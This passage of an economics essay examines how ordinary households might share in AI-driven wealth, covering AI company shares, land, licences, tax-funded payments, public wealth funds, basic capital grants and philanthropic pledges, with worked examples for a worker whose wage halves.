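A share pays its owner through dividends, or through a higher price when she sells it. Trammell and Patel expect dividends on shares as a whole to rise after advanced AI but note that prices may fall, which could happen if interest rates rose. If a share pays 3 a year and investors want a return of 5%, they will pay 60 for it. If the dividend doubles to 6 but investors now want 12%, they will pay only 50. An owner living on the dividends then has twice the income, but one who has lost her job and must sell shares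 to pay the rent gets less for them.

Many savers acquire shares in newly listed AI companies without choosing to. Index funds, which hold every company on a list, had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects Anthropic to reach American retirement accounts in the same way. These funds have to buy even when the price is high. Analysts at Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half what the sellers were asking.

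By the time a company lists, its early backers may already have made most of the gains. The venture capital firm Sound Ventures invested $435 million in Anthropic, and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values that stake at around $7 billion, 16 times as much. When shares traded at $88 a few days after the listing, a small investor who got them at the offer price of $83 was up about 6%, while one who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 21%.

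Buyers could still make a lot of money if Anthropic keeps growing. But Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, thinks the price "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If investors value several AI companies that way, shareholders could lose money even if AI succeeds, as many railway investors did.

### Stakes in unlisted companies

American rules generally limit private share offerings to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. Founders, staff and investment funds hold most of the other private shares.

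Working for a young AI company has been one of the best ways to get such a stake. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91. At the offer price, each option was worth about $80. But Anthropic had only around 5,300 employees in September, and the skills that got them hired were rare.

Other people can own unlisted companies indirectly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all committed money to Anthropic before it listed, according to Fortune (2026), so anyone with shares in them had a small interest in it. Because these companies also sell groceries, advertisements, software and chips, even a very large rise in Anthropic's value would raise their share prices by much less.

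No market exists for shares in companies that have not been founded. A saver who became convinced in 2020 that AI would transform the economy could not have bought shares in Anthropic, even with unlimited money, because the company did not exist until 2021.

### Land and energy

AI needs sites, electricity and minerals, so the owners of these could collect rents and royalties as British coal owners did. Trammell and Patel think land might eventually become much more valuable if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Some land is still cheap. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and at that rate $20,000 would buy about 20 acres.

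Most of a house's price is usually for the building or for being close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy.

Owning land is risky if the new industry doesn't need it. Railway companies overpaid British landowners because they needed particular strips of land, but a company that could put solar panels in any of a hundred valleys has no reason to pay one owner much more than the others would accept. A pasture may also earn little for decades while its owner has to pay property tax on it.

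An investor could buy shares in electricity companies instead, but in much of the United States, regulators limit the returns a utility can earn. Governments are better placed than most individuals to profit from land and energy because they can tax both. Trammell and Patel think countries rich in the right resources may still be able to catch up with richer ones. They give the example of the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres. But they expect most poor countries to lose their best way of catching up, which is to put underused workers to better use.

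### Skills and licences

A skill will keep earning money as long as AI cannot do the same work more cheaply or customers prefer a person. A licence can keep earning money after the skill behind it no longer does. If the law requires a human engineer to sign the plans for a bridge, engineers will get paid for signing even when AI does all the calculations.

Anyone with enough time, money and ability can try to obtain either. Suppose a course costs $50,000, including lost wages, and leads to a job that pays $10,000 a year more. The student needs five years to recover the cost, and loses $20,000 if AI takes over the new job after three.

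People who leave automated jobs may crowd into the remaining jobs and push down pay, as newcomers did in hand-loom weaving. A licence can keep newcomers out, but like a guild privilege, it works only as long as the government enforces it and customers can't go elsewhere.

### A household that loses half its wage

A worker who earns $50,000 a year and has $20,000 in a broad share index is ahead of the 42% of Americans with no shares. If AI halved her wage, she would lose $25,000 a year.

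To replace one year's loss without spending her original savings, she needs a gain of $25,000, so her shares must rise to $45,000, or 2.25 times their starting value. She has to replace another year's loss the following year.

To replace the income permanently, she needs a fund of $625,000 if she can safely spend 4% of it each year ($25,000 ÷ 0.04). Her shares would have to become 31 times as valuable to reach that amount, or 42 times as valuable if she can safely spend only 3%. In the main example in Chen's model, dividends on AI shares only triple.

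A saver with $20,000 in an index fund would gain little from a boom in one company. If the index had 1.5% of its money in Anthropic, her share of the company would be worth $300, and a tenfold rise would earn her $2,700. She could put all $20,000 into Anthropic instead, but she might lose it.

Cheaper goods would help more. If AI reduced her cost of living by 30%, $35,000 would buy everything she used to buy. She would then be short by $10,000 a year and would need $250,000, or 12.5 times her savings, to cover the gap.

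An early warning would help, but she still couldn't replace most of what she lost. Suppose she had ten years' notice, saved $5,000 a year and earned 5% after inflation. She would have about $95,000, which would pay her $3,800 a year, or 15% of the loss. With two years' notice, the same plan would replace about 5%. Most of her wealth is her future pay, which she can't sell in advance to buy shares.

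### Do people act on a warning?

In several experiments, researchers have given people information about automation and then asked about their plans or political views. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes three such experiments with Americans. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

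For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon gave about 2,400 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. An early date did little to make people more worried about losing their jobs or more supportive of retraining programmes and a basic income.

Warnings about a person's own job may work better. Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner surveyed a representative sample in Germany for *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023). People, especially those in the most exposed jobs, tended to underestimate how easily machines could do their work. When the researchers told a randomly chosen group the estimated automation risk for their own occupation, willingness to train rose about five percentage points among the most exposed.

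In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh studied a representative sample of American workers. Information about the chance of losing a job to automation made them more willing to join a union and more supportive of taxes and government payments. Those who feared automation most were also more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, but this was only a correlation.

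These experiments measured what people said soon after reading something. Someone who says in a survey that she would take a course may never enrol, and none of the four studies shows that a warning made people save more.

Bond prices provide indirect evidence about saving. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term interest rates on American bonds fell, on average, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have wanted to save more because they feared for their future incomes, or they may have expected slower growth, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary households.

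People may believe a warning and still not act on it. The worker in the example would have to give up a tenth of her pay for ten years to replace 15% of her loss, and she might reasonably decide to spend the money while she had it. She would give up much less by supporting a political solution, though her one vote is unlikely to decide anything.

### Rights to tax-funded payments

Many people already have a claim that pays out when they stop working. American workers usually qualify for a Social Security pension after about ten years of employment. But these pensions are funded mainly by a 12.4% tax on wages, shared between worker and employer. When the worker in the example loses $25,000 of pay, the system loses $3,100 a year in tax revenue.

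A claim to future Social Security benefits is also weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court decided in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to such benefits. Congress can therefore reduce them, which is another commitment problem. Still, Ho points out that rich countries support pensioners, and also disabled and destitute people whose work has little market value.

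A universal payment large enough to replace the worker's loss would be very expensive today. Paying $25,000 a year to every American adult would cost about $6.7 trillion, or roughly a fifth of what the country produces. In an economy ten times as large, the same payment would take about 2% of output.

Revenue from a tax on capital would not shrink along with wages. The Federal Reserve estimated that the richest 1% of Americans owned about $55 trillion in 2025. A 2% annual tax on that would raise $1.1 trillion, or around $4,000 for each adult, if nobody moved money abroad to avoid it. Founders whose wealth consists of shares might have to sell some to pay the tax. A government could avoid this by accepting payment in shares, which would give it the beginnings of a public wealth fund.

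### Public wealth funds and grants of capital

According to Ho, the proposals for sharing AI wealth differ mainly in how much control they give citizens over the capital. The table shows four, starting with the one that gives citizens the least control.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | How they could influence AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | By electing politicians who tax and regulate the companies |
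| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | Through a government that is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting those shares, if they carry votes |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines or buildings of their own | By shutting them down |

A government can tax only firms that do business within its borders, but a public wealth fund can receive dividends from firms it holds shares in wherever they operate. This advantage matters especially to countries without large AI companies. Norway has used its oil revenue to build a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or around $350,000 for each inhabitant. The fund invests abroad, so Norwegians own part of many foreign companies. Few countries have enough spare revenue to copy this quickly.

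Under the proposal mentioned earlier, the public would get half of AI companies' stock. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) gives OpenAI's value as $852 billion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $980 billion, or $2,900 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $115 a year. For that payment to reach $25,000, the two companies would have to be more than 200 times as valuable.

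Existing shareholders, including pension savers, would bear the cost of this proposal, and investors might put less money into new AI companies if they expected to lose half their stake. Companies might also move abroad. But if the law applied to every future AI company, the public would own half of firms that nobody has founded yet, which no private investor can arrange.

Governments can cut what a public fund pays. Alaska invests oil money in a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, but residents own no shares in it. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's highest court upheld the veto the following year.

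Universal basic capital would give people shares. The United States began a small version in 2026 under a 2025 law. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028 whose parents sign up. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child can't withdraw it before turning 18. At around 3.6 million births a year, the programme costs at most about $3.6 billion annually.

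If the accounts earn 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 will grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose parents add the full amount every year will have over $140,000, almost 60 times as much as a child whose parents add nothing. The grant gives poorer children some capital, but the accounts also give richer families another way to widen the gap.

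Owners may also sell too soon. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers accumulated large stakes. Ho suggests that a government could restrict sales and stop people borrowing against a future basic income. Such rules protect people from a bad bargain, but like strict settlement, they can also prevent a family from selling an asset that is losing value.

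Ho gives three reasons why a government might hand out capital rather than cash. People might save too little of the cash or invest it badly. Spreading ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can buy private investments that small savers can't. People who doubt these reasons may prefer cash, which recipients could use to buy shares if they wanted them.

The most unusual proposal in Ho's list is to give citizens physical equipment that they can shut down or destroy. This would restore something like the ability to strike, because people who owned some of the robots or part of the power supply could stop production even after their work had lost its value.

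Ho acknowledges the immense risks of building such switches into critical infrastructure. A criminal or foreign government might gain control of them, and one angry owner could cut off a hospital's electricity. Millions of owners would also struggle to organise a shutdown, for the same reason large groups of workers struggle to organise a strike. And companies would have a strong reason to build machines without switches, just as shippers began packing containers away from the docks.

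Relying on generosity would give citizens the least control. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. If the founders divided the full amount equally among Americans, each person would get a single payment of about $330. The OpenAI Foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the foundation may give much more once OpenAI goes public, but the public has no legal right to a particular amount.
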